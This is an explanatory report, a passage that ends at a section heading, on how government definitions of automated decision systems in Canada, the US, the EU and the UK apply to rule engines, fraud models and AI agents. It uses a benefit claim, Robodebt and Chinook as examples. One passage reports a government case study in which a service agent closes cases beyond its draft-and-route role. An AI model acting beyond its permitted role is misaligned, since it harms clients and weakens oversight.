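# How Government Definitions of Automated Decision Systems Apply to Rule Engines, Predictive Models and AI Agents

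## What a scope definition does, and three kinds of system it must sort

Government departments use software to help decide who receives a benefit, a visa, a permit or a job interview. An automated decision system is software that makes such a decision about a person or organisation, or helps an official make it. Many of these systems apply fixed conditions, such as an income limit, while others estimate probabilities from past cases. Departments are also starting to use AI agents, in which a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) chooses a series of steps and carries them out through other software.

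Several governments have written rules for automated decision systems, and each rule has a scope definition that determines which systems it covers. Most of these definitions predate AI agents, so officials now have to apply them to systems the drafters probably did not have in mind.

### What a department owes once a system is in scope

Five kinds of duty recur across the rules: an impact assessment before launch, a notice to the people affected, an explanation of the result, review by a human, and a public record. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has all five, so it is the clearest example of what a scope definition does. The Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that manages the federal public service, launched the directive in March 2019. Departments have had to comply since April 2020, and the current version dates from 24 June 2025, according to the Government of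 Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

A department with a system in scope starts with the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about what the department has done to reduce the risk, worth up to 75. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (60 of the 75) deducts 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

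Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it in Level III. With 60 mitigation points, the score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and the system moves to Level II. Oddly, officials who do not know the answer to a question are instructed to pick the lowest-scoring option, which makes a system look safer when they know less about it.

The level affects how much protection the applicant gets. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, software may issue decisions at Levels I and II without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A Level III system also needs approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board itself. For the lowest-impact systems, the department only has to publish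 a general explanation of common results. At higher levels, it must explain each refusal of a benefit to the person who received it. Public notice starts at Level II. Peer review by an outside expert also starts at that level, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and the department must publish the review or a summary before launch. The June 2025 amendment added to the duties on transparency, testing and senior accountability.

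These requirements do not apply to a system outside the definition. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives the example of software that restricts a programme to people aged 18 or over, where the regulation clearly sets that limit. The department does not have to assess the software's impact, give notice or publish a record, however many people the software turns away.

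Other law still applies to systems outside the directive. The same guide says departments must meet requirements on privacy, security and information management for these systems, and it encourages them to follow the directive voluntarily. Administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers, applies to the decision whatever tool the official used, so a person can still challenge an unlawful or unfair refusal and use any appeal the statute provides. But administrative law mostly protects people after the fact, and only if they know enough to complain. The directive requires a department to test the system and publish its assessment before issuing any refusals, and people lose that safeguard when a system falls outside the definition.

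### Four sets of rules

The other three jurisdictions attach different duties to scope, and the rules differ just as much in legal force.

The main US text is a 2025 memorandum to federal agencies from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* and cited as M-25-21. It replaced a 2024 memorandum, and the White House list of memoranda, which runs to June 2026, shows no successor. Agencies have to list their AI uses in an annual inventory and post a public version, but the heavier duties apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects on matters such as a person's rights, safety or access to government services. For those uses, an agency has to test the system before deployment, complete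 an impact assessment, monitor results, train the operators, keep humans accountable and, when appropriate, offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that does not comply has to stop using the AI function.

OMB's memorandum lists decisions on federal benefits among the uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. But it binds only the agencies and, by its own terms, creates no rights or obligations for the public, so citing it in court would probably not help a claimant.

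A second memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers contracts for large language models. Because it applies to purchases, it can cover the model inside an AI agent whether or not the agent makes decisions about people. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their procurement policies, and the memorandum expires two years after its issue unless OMB's director extends it.

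The European Union has two relevant regulations, both directly binding. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers solely automated decisions, meaning those made by officials or companies without meaningful human involvement, that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Lawyers long disputed whether the article prohibits such decisions or only gives people a right to object. De Cooman examines this and three other controversies over the article in light of the Court of Justice's judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The court read the article as a prohibition in principle, with exceptions. The GDPR also requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions. A ruling of 27 February 2025, described in Rödl & Partner's *France*, clarified how much they must disclose when the calculation method is a trade secret.

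The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems by risk. Its high-risk category includes listed uses in public benefits, policing and migration. The chapter *European Union* (2026), in the Italian Journal of Public Law, notes that the Act places duties on public bodies that use AI, including assessing the effects on fundamental rights, but is not a code for automated administrative decisions. Those duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. It postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 (European Parliament briefing *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

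In December 2026, a benefits system can therefore be classed as high-risk while the authority running it has none of the high-risk duties. Article 22 fills part of this gap because the amended text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, leaves data protection law in force alongside the Act.

The United Kingdom regulates these systems through a transparency policy and a statute. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) requires central government bodies to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that either has a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect or interacts directly with the public. The government's guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), ties this duty to spending approval for some projects. A department that does not commit to publishing must explain why, but does not automatically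 lose the money. The standard requires only the record. The requirements for notice to the individual and human review come from data protection law, which changed on 5 February 2026, when section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, considers the 2026 changes the most material departure from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. The new provisions still apply only to decisions that are solely automated.

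| Rule | Legal force | Current version | What scope triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Treasury Board policy, binding on federal departments | 24 June 2025 | Published impact assessment, testing and recourse; notice, explanation, peer review and human decision according to impact level |
| US: OMB M-25-21 | Instruction to agencies; no rights for the public | 3 April 2025 | Inventory entry for AI uses; for high-impact AI also testing, impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a route of appeal |
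| US: OMB M-26-04 | Instruction to agencies | 11 December 2025, for two years | Contract terms for large language models |
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | Directly binding regulation | In application since 25 May 2018 | Ban on solely automated decisions, with exceptions that require safeguards |
| EU: AI Act | Directly binding regulation | 2024 text as amended with effect from 27 July 2026 | For listed high-risk uses, from 2 December 2027: duties on providers, and human oversight and rights assessment by public bodies |
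| UK: ATRS | Government policy for central government | Guidance of 7 February 2025 | Published record |
| UK: data protection law | Statute | 5 February 2026 | For solely automated decisions with significant effects: information, human intervention and a chance to contest |

In all four jurisdictions, the organisation that would carry the duties is the first to judge whether they apply. A recent American case shows how much that judgement can matter. M-25-21 lists hiring and pre-employment screening for federal jobs among the uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, told agencies that AI that supports applicant evaluation or pre-offer quality checks likely falls outside the category that needs extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI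 use in federal hiring* (2026).

OMB noted in 2025 that AI may form part of a high-impact process without its output being a principal basis for the decision. The same software can therefore be high-impact in one use and not in another. An official who concludes that a presumed high-impact use does not qualify must document this in writing for the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

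### One benefit claim, three kinds of system

An invented but ordinary case illustrates the kinds of system the definitions must sort. A 52-year-old woman with a back injury applies for a disability benefit. The law grants it to people whose condition keeps them from working and whose household income is below 1,800 a month.

A **rule engine** is software that applies conditions people wrote in advance. Someone in the department has turned the legal limit into an instruction: if monthly household income is 1,800 or more, refuse; otherwise pass the claim on. The same input always produces the same output, and anyone who can read the rules can trace why a claim failed. Errors come from the rules or the data. Suppose the woman earns 1,650 a month, but the tax record shows 1,950 because it includes a one-off insurance payment. The engine refuses her claim unless someone has written an exception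 for one-off payments.

A **predictive model** learns from past cases to produce a score or a class for a new one. To build a fraud model, the department gathers several years of old claims and marks those that investigators found fraudulent. A training procedure then finds the weights that best separate the fraudulent claims from the rest. A logistic regression, which is a simple version, adds up weighted facts about the claim and converts the total *z* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

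Suppose training produced a baseline of −4, a weight of 2.0 if another claimant uses the same bank account, and a weight of 0.5 if the applicant moved house in the past month. The woman has just moved, and she shares an account with her husband, who also claims a benefit. Her total is −4 + 2.0 + 0.5 = −1.5, which gives a fraud score of about 18%. With a separate account, her score would have been about 3%.

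The model learned the weight of 2.0 from the old cases, including any habits investigators had when they picked claims to look into, and nobody in the department chose it. People do choose how to act on the score. If the department sends every claim above 15% to an investigator, her claim waits for an investigation; if the threshold is 20%, it goes straight through. The model refuses nothing in either case, and the rules differ on whether its score counts as a decision or part of one.

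An **AI agent** plans steps and acts through other software to reach a goal. It is built around a large language model, which by itself only produces text. The surrounding software gives the model a goal, instructions and a list of tools it may use, such as a file search, a database query, a letter template or a command that changes the status of a case. The model's output names the next step. The software carries out that step and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished.

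The agent might begin the cycle on the woman's claim by opening the file and finding that the medical report is eighteen months old, while the programme requires one from the past year. It would write to her for a newer report, query the tax database for her income, run the rule engine on the figure and call the fraud model for a score. It would then draft a letter with the outcome and, if its permissions allow, send the letter and close the claim.

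Governments are already considering similar systems. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* lists, among possible uses, agents that review incoming applications, check them against eligibility rules, retrieve files from internal systems, make recommendations and pass doubtful cases to a human.

The agent differs from the older systems in two ways. Its path is not fixed in advance, so a different claim would produce a different sequence of queries and letters, and an auditor has to reconstruct the path from a log because no rulebook sets it out. It also takes actions, within permissions that an administrator can change in minutes. With only read and draft permissions, the agent assists a caseworker on the woman's claim, but one more permission would let it end the claim with no caseworker involved.

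That boundary can also fail by accident. In an illustrative case study, the Government of Canada describes a service agent that should only draft replies and route cases. During a surge in demand, it starts closing cases because certain reply actions in the ticketing system automatically mark them as resolved, and some clients get incomplete service. The equivalent for a benefit claim would be a case closed without a refusal or a payment.

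### Five questions

The three kinds of system overlap, as the agent's use of the other two shows, and a drafter cannot sort them with one criterion. Whoever writes a scope definition has to settle five things:

1. **Which technology?** The definition may cover any software that assists or replaces an official's judgement, or only software that counts as AI, in which case the income-limit engine probably drops out.
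2. **Which decisions?** The definition may reach only the final ruling on the claim, or also the fraud score, the request for a new medical report and the closing of the file.
3. **How much automation?** The rule may apply whenever software contributes to the result, only when its output is the main ground for it, or only when no human is meaningfully involved.
4. **What unit?** Someone has to say whether the agent, the rule engine and the fraud model are one system or three.
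5. **Which exemptions?** The rule may leave out certain institutions, systems older than a given date, or systems still in testing.

A system that fails on any one of these questions is outside the rule. Canada's scope guide lists five elements, and a system must meet all of them. Three (use by a federal department, development after 1 April 2020, and use in production) belong under the last question, so the sorting depends mostly on the other two, the decision and the replacement of human judgement.

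## Which technologies the definitions cover

An AI agent will probably meet all of these definitions. A rule engine that compares household income with a legal limit may be covered in one country but not in another, because the definitions use different tests. Canada's test is whether software takes over some of an official's judgement. The AI rules in the United States and the European Union depend on how the software came to behave as it does.

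### Canada: software that assists or replaces judgement

Canada's directive defines an automated decision system as "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat then lists techniques, including rules-based systems, regression and neural nets. It does not name generative AI, which is software that produces text or images. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which sets out the redraft that officials circulated before the latest amendment, does not name it either. The government's summary of the June 2025 changes does not mention the definition.

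The omission has little effect, because the listed techniques are only examples. The Government of Canada's scope guide, dated the same day as the June 2025 amendment, lists generative AI and robotic process automation (software that repeats a clerk's clicks and keystrokes across several programs) among the techniques a covered system might use. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure around AI, suggests that the phrase "assists or replaces" may extend to an agent that delegates tasks or carries out transactions. The Government of Canada's guide on agents is more cautious and tells departments to consult on whether the directive applies.

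The 2023 text also defined AI, as technology that performs "tasks that would ordinarily require biological brainpower to accomplish". Read literally, that covers a pocket calculator. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed deleting this definition and adding one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to the broader Policy on Service and Digital. The OECD's version describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027*, published in March 2025, quoted the OECD's wording but noted that the directive still had its own. The summary of the June 2025 amendment mentions greater consistency across the policy suite, which was one aim of the proposal, but does not name either definition. Replacing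 the definition would hardly affect the directive's scope, since a system can fall under the directive whether or not it is AI.

Read literally, "any technology that assists judgement" would cover much office software, but the Government of Canada's scope guide excludes software that automates a calculation, applies straightforward criteria from a law or regulation, or follows legislated rules without replacing judgement. This excludes the age limit mentioned earlier, as well as software that sorts applications by province of residence or checks that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field. But even a simple system can be in scope if officials drew on their own experience and discretion to write its rules.

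A rule engine can therefore be in or out of scope in Canada, depending on who made its rules. In the invented disability claim, the law sets the limit of 1,800 a month, so simply comparing income with that figure is out of scope. But somebody also had to decide whether a one-off insurance payment counts as income, and whether two adults at one address form a household. If the regulation answers those questions, the engine only applies the law. If it doesn't, and officials decided them while writing the code, the engine applies their judgement to every later claim and is in scope. A department can find out only by comparing the engine with the regulation rule by rule.

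### The United States: a broad definition with a carve-out

OMB uses a definition of AI that Congress enacted in 2018, in section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. It has five alternatives, and a system needs to meet only one:

- it performs tasks in varying and unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or learns from experience and improves with data;
- it solves tasks that call for human-like perception, thought, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
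- its designers meant it to think or act like a human, as with neural networks;
- it is a set of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
- its designers meant it to act rationally, a group that includes an "intelligent software agent" that pursues goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning and acting.

The textbook term "intelligent software agent" predates agents that run on large language models but fits them well. The agent in the disability case reads a file, determines that the medical report is too old, and requests a new one, so it perceives, plans and acts in the sense Congress described. OMB did not need to amend anything to cover these agents.

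Rule engines could also have counted as AI, since deciding whether someone qualifies for a benefit is arguably a cognitive task. OMB excluded them in interpretive notes that it wrote for its 2024 memorandum and kept in 2025. The notes exclude robotic process automation and any other system that only follows human-defined rules or repeats an observed practice exactly. They also specify that no system is too simple to count as AI because it has few parameters or little training data. OMB's definition therefore covers the fraud model from the disability example, a logistic regression with two weights, but not the income-limit engine, even if that engine contains ten thousand rules.

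Congress adopted a different definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. *International definitions of AI*, a collection from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), reproduces part of it. Under this definition, an AI system must abstract what it perceives into models "through analysis in an automated manner" and then use "model inference" to formulate options. A rule engine whose rules were written by a person has no such model, so the wording excludes it without needing an explanatory note.

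### The European Union: what "infers" means

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break the definition into seven elements. An AI system is machine-based, has some level of autonomy, may adapt after deployment and pursues explicit or implicit objectives. It also "infers" from its input "how to generate outputs", and these outputs, which may be a forecast, a piece of text, a suggestion or a ruling, can affect the physical or digital world. The guidelines, dated 29 July 2025, are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

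Most of these elements exclude very little. All software runs on machines, and the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. The autonomy requirement excludes only systems under full manual control. The European Commission considers a system sufficiently autonomous if it takes manual input and then generates an output by itself. An income-limit engine arguably does this when a clerk enters 1,950 and it returns a refusal. Whether the definition covers a system therefore depends almost entirely on the inference requirement.

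In ordinary usage, the fraud model infers when it turns the facts of a claim into a score of 18%. The European Commission reads "infers how to generate" more widely, to include the building phase, when a system derives its model or algorithm through AI techniques. The fraud model qualifies under this reading because training, not a person, produced the weight of 2.0 for a shared bank account. In the income-limit engine, a person entered the figure of 1,800. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that rest on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

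That leaves the status of rule engines unsettled, because recital 12 also recognises two families of AI technique, machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The latter work from knowledge that human experts have encoded. A 2022 draft of the Act, which the IAPP also reproduces, named both families in the definition itself, and the final text moved them to the recital. The European Commission gives early medical expert systems, in which people also wrote the rules, as an example of the knowledge-based kind.

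Suppose the benefits department stores three rules: people who share an address and a bank account form a household, a household's income is the sum of its members' incomes, and a household with an income of 1,800 or more gets nothing. A deductive engine starts from the facts of a claim, applies whichever rule fits, adds the conclusion to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. A programmer could instead write the same rules as a fixed sequence of instructions, and both versions would refuse the same people. But the Commission's list of AI techniques includes deductive engines, expert systems and the chaining of facts, so the engine may count as an AI system while the fixed sequence does not. The guidelines also mention "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the AI kind.

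### Four exclusions, and an objection to them

The European Commission also describes systems that can infer "in a narrow manner" but may still fall outside the definition. The first group is software that improves mathematical optimisation, such as machine learning that speeds up a physics simulation of clouds, or that predicts network traffic so that a satellite can allocate bandwidth. These systems use learning to make an established calculation faster. According to the Commission, one sign that a system does no more than "basic data processing" is that its use has been well established for many years.

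The Commission excludes basic data processing, meaning systems that follow fixed instructions without any "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of their life, such as a database filter or an ordinary spreadsheet. It also excludes software for descriptive statistics and charts, and gives the example of a sales dashboard that shows totals and trends but does not recommend which products to promote.

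A third exclusion covers classical heuristics, which are experience-based shortcuts for finding an approximate answer. The European Commission gives the example of a chess program that searches ahead through possible moves and scores positions with a formula its programmers wrote. Excluding such a program is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines, which list search methods among the logic-based AI techniques.

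Finally, the Commission excludes simple prediction systems. If a basic statistical rule can match a system's performance, the system is not AI "due to its performance", even when it technically relies on machine learning. Examples include forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average and predicting how long a support request will take from the average time past requests took.

The optimisation passage caused the most confusion because it names linear and logistic regression, which many public bodies use to score people. Before the guidelines appeared, Hub France IA's *Definitions AI Act* (2024) had read Article 3(1) as covering both, along with decision trees and every other system whose behaviour results from learning on data. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) defended that conclusion against the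 first version of the Commission's guidelines, arguing that they mention regression only as an optimisation method. The guidelines distinguish changes that improve a system's computational performance from changes to its "decision making models". On ICCL's reading, a regression that helps decide who gets public assistance involves the second kind of change and so stays in scope.

The ICCL also objected to the Commission's view that a method can infer and still be basic data processing. Under Recital 12, inference goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", and the ICCL reads this to mean that any one of the three is enough. The ICCL called the Commission's reasoning bizarre, arguing that neither the age of a technique nor its performance affects whether it infers. It published these objections in February 2025, and the passages it criticised are still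 in the July text.

The ICCL is probably right about regression. The European Commission lists "fraud detection systems that are trained on labelled transaction data" as an example of AI and sets no minimum level of sophistication. A logistic regression that learned from old claims fits that description. The performance exclusion is harder to dismiss. If the department's fraud score were no better than a simple average, that would be an argument for excluding it from the Act.

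### The United Kingdom: complex algorithms, and no technology test

The UK's transparency standard covers algorithmic tools, which are products that use "complex algorithms" to help with a specific problem. The government meant the term to be broad, and it includes statistical models as well as AI. But the standard sets no threshold for complexity. The fraud model and the agent fairly clearly qualify, and a single comparison with an income limit probably does not. An engine with several hundred interacting benefit rules is harder to classify, because the rules are simple individually but not in combination. The standard only requires departments to publish a record, so a department in doubt loses little by treating such an engine as complex.

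In EU and UK data protection law, Article 22 of the GDPR and its UK replacement apply to decisions based on automated processing of personal data, whether a one-line script or a neural network does the processing. These laws narrow their scope by how far the decision is automated.

### Robodebt under these rules

The Australian government's debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a good test of the definitions because its software was so simple. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the benefits agency for each fortnight. Where the average was higher, the agency told the person to explain the difference. If the person did not provide adequate evidence, the agency raised a debt based on the average.

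In an invented example, a man has no work for 13 fortnights and claims a benefit, correctly reporting no income. He then finds a job and earns 2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year, or 26,000 in total. The software spreads this evenly across the year and assigns him an income of 1,000 in every fortnight, including those when he had none. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above 100, the software calculates that he was overpaid by (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = 450 in each fortnight he claimed. Over 13 fortnights, this creates a false debt of 5,850.

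Australian law based the benefit on income in each fortnight, and in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt raised in this way was unlawful. By then it had raised about A$1.76 billion of such debts against some 433,000 people, according to the court's 2021 judgment approving a settlement.

OMB's definition would have left Robodebt out because people wrote every step of the calculation. The AI Act would also have left it out, because the software did no learning, reasoning or modelling and so counts as basic data processing. Even if assuming an average income were a kind of prediction, it would fall under the exclusion for simple prediction, for which the European Commission's examples are nearly all averages. The Act lists public benefits as a high-risk area, but only for systems that meet its definition of AI. Under the UK's transparency standard, a department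 could have argued that division by 26 is not a complex algorithm. The technology would not have kept Robodebt outside EU or UK data protection law.

Canada's directive would probably have covered the scheme's software, although the scheme's designers could have argued that averaging is a calculation, which the scope guide excludes. But the law did not prescribe this calculation. Officials chose it as a substitute for evidence that compliance staff had previously sought from employers, so the software replaced some human judgement. A department that sincerely believed the law required averaging would have concluded that the directive did not apply, because of the same mistake that made the system unlawful.

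### Chinook, a spreadsheet that officers decide with

Canada has had its own dispute over a simple tool, Chinook, which runs in Microsoft Excel. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, introduced it in March 2018 to help officers process applications from visitors, students and temporary workers. According to IRCC's *Processing aids*, Chinook pulls an applicant's information from the department's main case system onto one screen, so officers do not have to wait for several screens to load. Officers can then prepare their decision, and their reasons if they refuse, in the tool and export them to the case system. The department credits Chinook with raising the number of applications processed by up to 35% in some offices.

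IRCC has said consistently that Chinook neither makes nor recommends decisions. IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for the parliamentary immigration committee, states that Chinook uses no AI or advanced analytics and has "no built-in decision-making algorithms". Sean Fraser, then immigration minister, told the same committee that "it's a spreadsheet", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Reporters and lawyers were less sure. The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* pointed out that Chinook has a decision-maker module, although the department does not call Chinook a decision-making tool.

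That module offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal, which they can adapt to the applicant, according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026). The paper adds that Chinook displays risk indicators from a separate analytics tool. According to IRCC's briefing, officers also enter keywords and indicators that flag a concern or a reason to speed up a file, such as travel to a wedding or a conference. The department withholds the keywords tied to investigative techniques and risk profiles because it fears that releasing them would encourage fraud.

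Canada's directive is not limited to AI, so denying that Chinook is AI does not put it out of scope. That denial would be a good argument under the US or EU definitions, since OMB excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules and the European Commission excludes ordinary spreadsheets and visualisation software. The Government of Canada's scope guide includes systems that present information from multiple sources to an officer and systems that generate a summary an officer uses to determine eligibility. IRCC could reply that Chinook draws on one case system and so does not combine sources. But IRCC itself says the tool displays notes produced by advanced analytics or other automated tools, and a flag that directs an officer's attention to a risk assists judgement on any ordinary reading. Chinook's technology therefore probably falls under the directive. Whether the directive applies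 to a tool launched in 2018, before the directive's start date, is a separate question.

The department moved some way towards this view under pressure. The IRCC briefing states that, after two reports from the immigration committee, the department was preparing an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for Chinook. The briefing is dated February 2024 but gives autumn 2023 as the expected completion date.

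Courts have mostly treated the question as irrelevant. According to the same briefing, the Federal Court held in *Haghshenas* that the test is whether the decision is reasonable, and that an officer's use of Chinook does not matter. In Canadian law, a reasonable decision must be justified, transparent and intelligible, as the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* explains. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* criticises the court's approach in two other cases, *Mehrara* and *Jahanian*. The court accepted the department's description of Chinook as a visual aid and so did not order the department to produce the tool, which left nobody outside able to check whether the description was accurate.

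No court or regulator has ruled on most of the combinations below, so the entries are readings of the texts. They concern technology alone.

| System | Canada's directive | US M-25-21 | EU AI Act | EU and UK data protection law | UK transparency standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income-limit engine | Out if the law fixes every rule; otherwise in | Out | Out, unless it works like an expert system | In | Probably out |
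| Fraud model (logistic regression) | In | In | Probably in | In | In |
| AI agent | In | In | In | In | In |
| Robodebt's averaging | Probably in | Out | Out | In | Doubtful |
| Chinook | Probably in | Out | Out | In | Doubtful |

### How broad is too broad

Most drafters who leave out rule engines do so because they fear that a definition including them would have no clear limit. New York City ran into that problem early. Its Local Law 49 of 2018, which set up a task force to recommend how the city should handle automated decision systems, defined them as "computerized implementations of algorithms" used to make decisions or assist in making them, whether or not they involved AI.

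City officials objected that a broad definition would cover calculators and spreadsheet formulas. Several task force members from universities and advocacy groups suspected that a narrower one would let agencies leave out the most harmful tools, many of which were technically simple. They also complained that the city would not give them a list of the systems it used, so they had to debate the definition in the abstract. The task force's November 2019 report offered general recommendations but no agreed list of systems. Local Law 35 of 2022, which requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools, later adopted a narrower definition. It focuses on machine learning, predictive analytics and similar methods, and excludes basic processes such as calculators and spreadsheets, at least when they do not materially affect people's rights.

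There are good arguments both for and against excluding ordinary software from the definitions. Nearly every government decision now involves software, and a rule that treats a spell-checker like a fraud model will overwhelm the people who enforce it. But Chinook is a spreadsheet, and Robodebt needed little more than basic arithmetic. An exclusion for spreadsheets and calculators would work badly unless, like New York's, it also depends on the tool's effect.

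The Government of Canada uses examples to show which systems its definition covers. It lists email spam filters, cost calculations from published prices and chatbots that direct people to government websites as out of scope. Its in-scope examples include a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action and software that estimates the probability that a transaction is fraudulent. Examples are less tidy than a technical criterion, but an official can apply them without knowing how the software works internally.

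### Systems that mix rules and models

Technology tests treat each system as a single kind of technology, but agents often combine more than one. When the agent in the disability case runs the rule engine and gets a refusal, a language model has chosen the steps, but a rule that a person wrote has determined the result.

A rule engine combined with a language model meets the technology criteria of every definition, at least if the two are treated as a single system, because the exclusions for rule-based software apply only when the software is purely rule-based. OMB's exclusion covers systems that follow *only* human-defined rules, and recital 12 of the AI Act refers to rules defined *solely* by people. Whether the heavier American duties apply is less clear, since they depend on the AI output being a "principal basis" for the refusal, and here the rule engine supplied the reason.

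In the opposite mixture, a trained model looks like a rule engine. A department can train a decision tree, a model that splits past cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and then copy the finished tree into ordinary code as a list of conditions. The code will contain statements such as "if the claimant moved in the past month and shares an account, investigate". That rule came from patterns in past cases, not from department staff. Under the European Commission's reading this is still AI, because inference can occur in the building phase and need not continue in use. OMB's exclusion does not apply either, because people did not define the rules. Canada's scope guide expressly covers systems that developed their own criteria, alone or in combination with human ones.

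A caseworker could give a language model the benefit regulation and ask for a program that applies it. Once installed, the program would process claims by itself without running the model, and the same claim would always get the same answer. It would be as traceable as any other rule engine, but it might also contain a choice that no official made, such as treating a one-off insurance payment as income.

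The texts do not settle whether a rule-based program written by a language model is itself an AI system. A strict reader of the AI Act could say it is, since its rules were not defined solely by people, and the European Commission's description of basic data processing requires that there be no learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle". The better argument is that the language model is the AI system and the program, which infers nothing, is only its output, just as a letter does not become AI because a model drafted it. If the program did count, so would any payroll or booking software that a programmer wrote with a model's help, and the exclusion for traditional software would gradually lose its effect. Review may also matter, because an official who checks each line against the regulation before adopting the program has a much stronger claim to have defined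 its rules than one who installs it unread.

OMB's wording has the same gap, and agencies will probably treat programs written by a model as ordinary software. The Canadian test works better here because it depends less on who or what wrote the program than on what the program does. The program is out of scope if all two hundred lines apply clear legal criteria, but in scope if the model filled a gap in the regulation, because it then contains a judgement.

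An agent can also produce such programs while working. It might write a short script to check one claimant's income, save it, and reuse it on the next thousand claims. The department would then have a new rule engine that it never decided to build, and the only record of when the rule was created would be in the agent's log.

### Should rule engines be left out?

The argument for excluding rule engines from the definitions is that their results are predictable and easy to trace, whereas a predictive model can reproduce bias from old cases and an agent can act in ways nobody planned. Several standard safeguards address those risks and are a poor fit for rule engines. An engine without training data has none to test for bias, and monitoring for drift makes little sense when the rules change only if someone edits them. Ministers and legislators can also be held accountable for a written rule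 in a way they cannot for a weight that a model learned from data. On this view, an agency with limited staff should focus on the systems it understands least.

This argument is weak because people may not trace a rule even when they can. Robodebt's formula required only primary-school arithmetic, yet the scheme ran for about four years. An obligation to examine it before launch would have helped. Canada's directive contains such an obligation. The 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat and the redraft that preceded the 2025 amendment both require departments to consult their lawyers at the concept stage. That duty, notice to the people affected, an explanation of each refusal and a route of appeal are all as useful for Robodebt's division by 26 as for a neural network.

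A test based on technology can also give agencies a reason to choose worse systems. If an agency replaces a careful fraud model with a crude rule, such as investigating everyone who has moved house recently, it avoids the federal AI duties in the United States and the high-risk duties due to apply in the EU, even though the rule may well treat people worse. An agent that only drafts letters still counts as AI, although it may escape the heavier duties because it makes no decisions.

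Governments can address overly broad definitions without narrowing them. Canada includes many simple systems and then scales the duties to their impact. New York's task force started with a broad definition and no such scale, so every dispute about including a system was also a dispute about the full set of duties. For decisions about individuals, the Canadian approach seems better. Its weakness is that the department that built a system is the first to interpret the word "judgment" in the definition. IRCC began its impact assessment of Chinook only after a parliamentary committee pressed for it.

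## What counts as a decision

Most of these rules apply only where software plays a part in a decision or something close to one, so even a neural network falls outside them if it only translates press releases. In the invented disability claim, a letter refusing the benefit is a decision under any of the rules. Other steps are harder to classify. The fraud model gives the woman a score of 18%, the agent asks her for a newer medical report, and the software might later close her file without anyone refusing her claim. Any of these could cost her weeks of income, and the rules differ on which ones count as decisions.

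### What each rule protects

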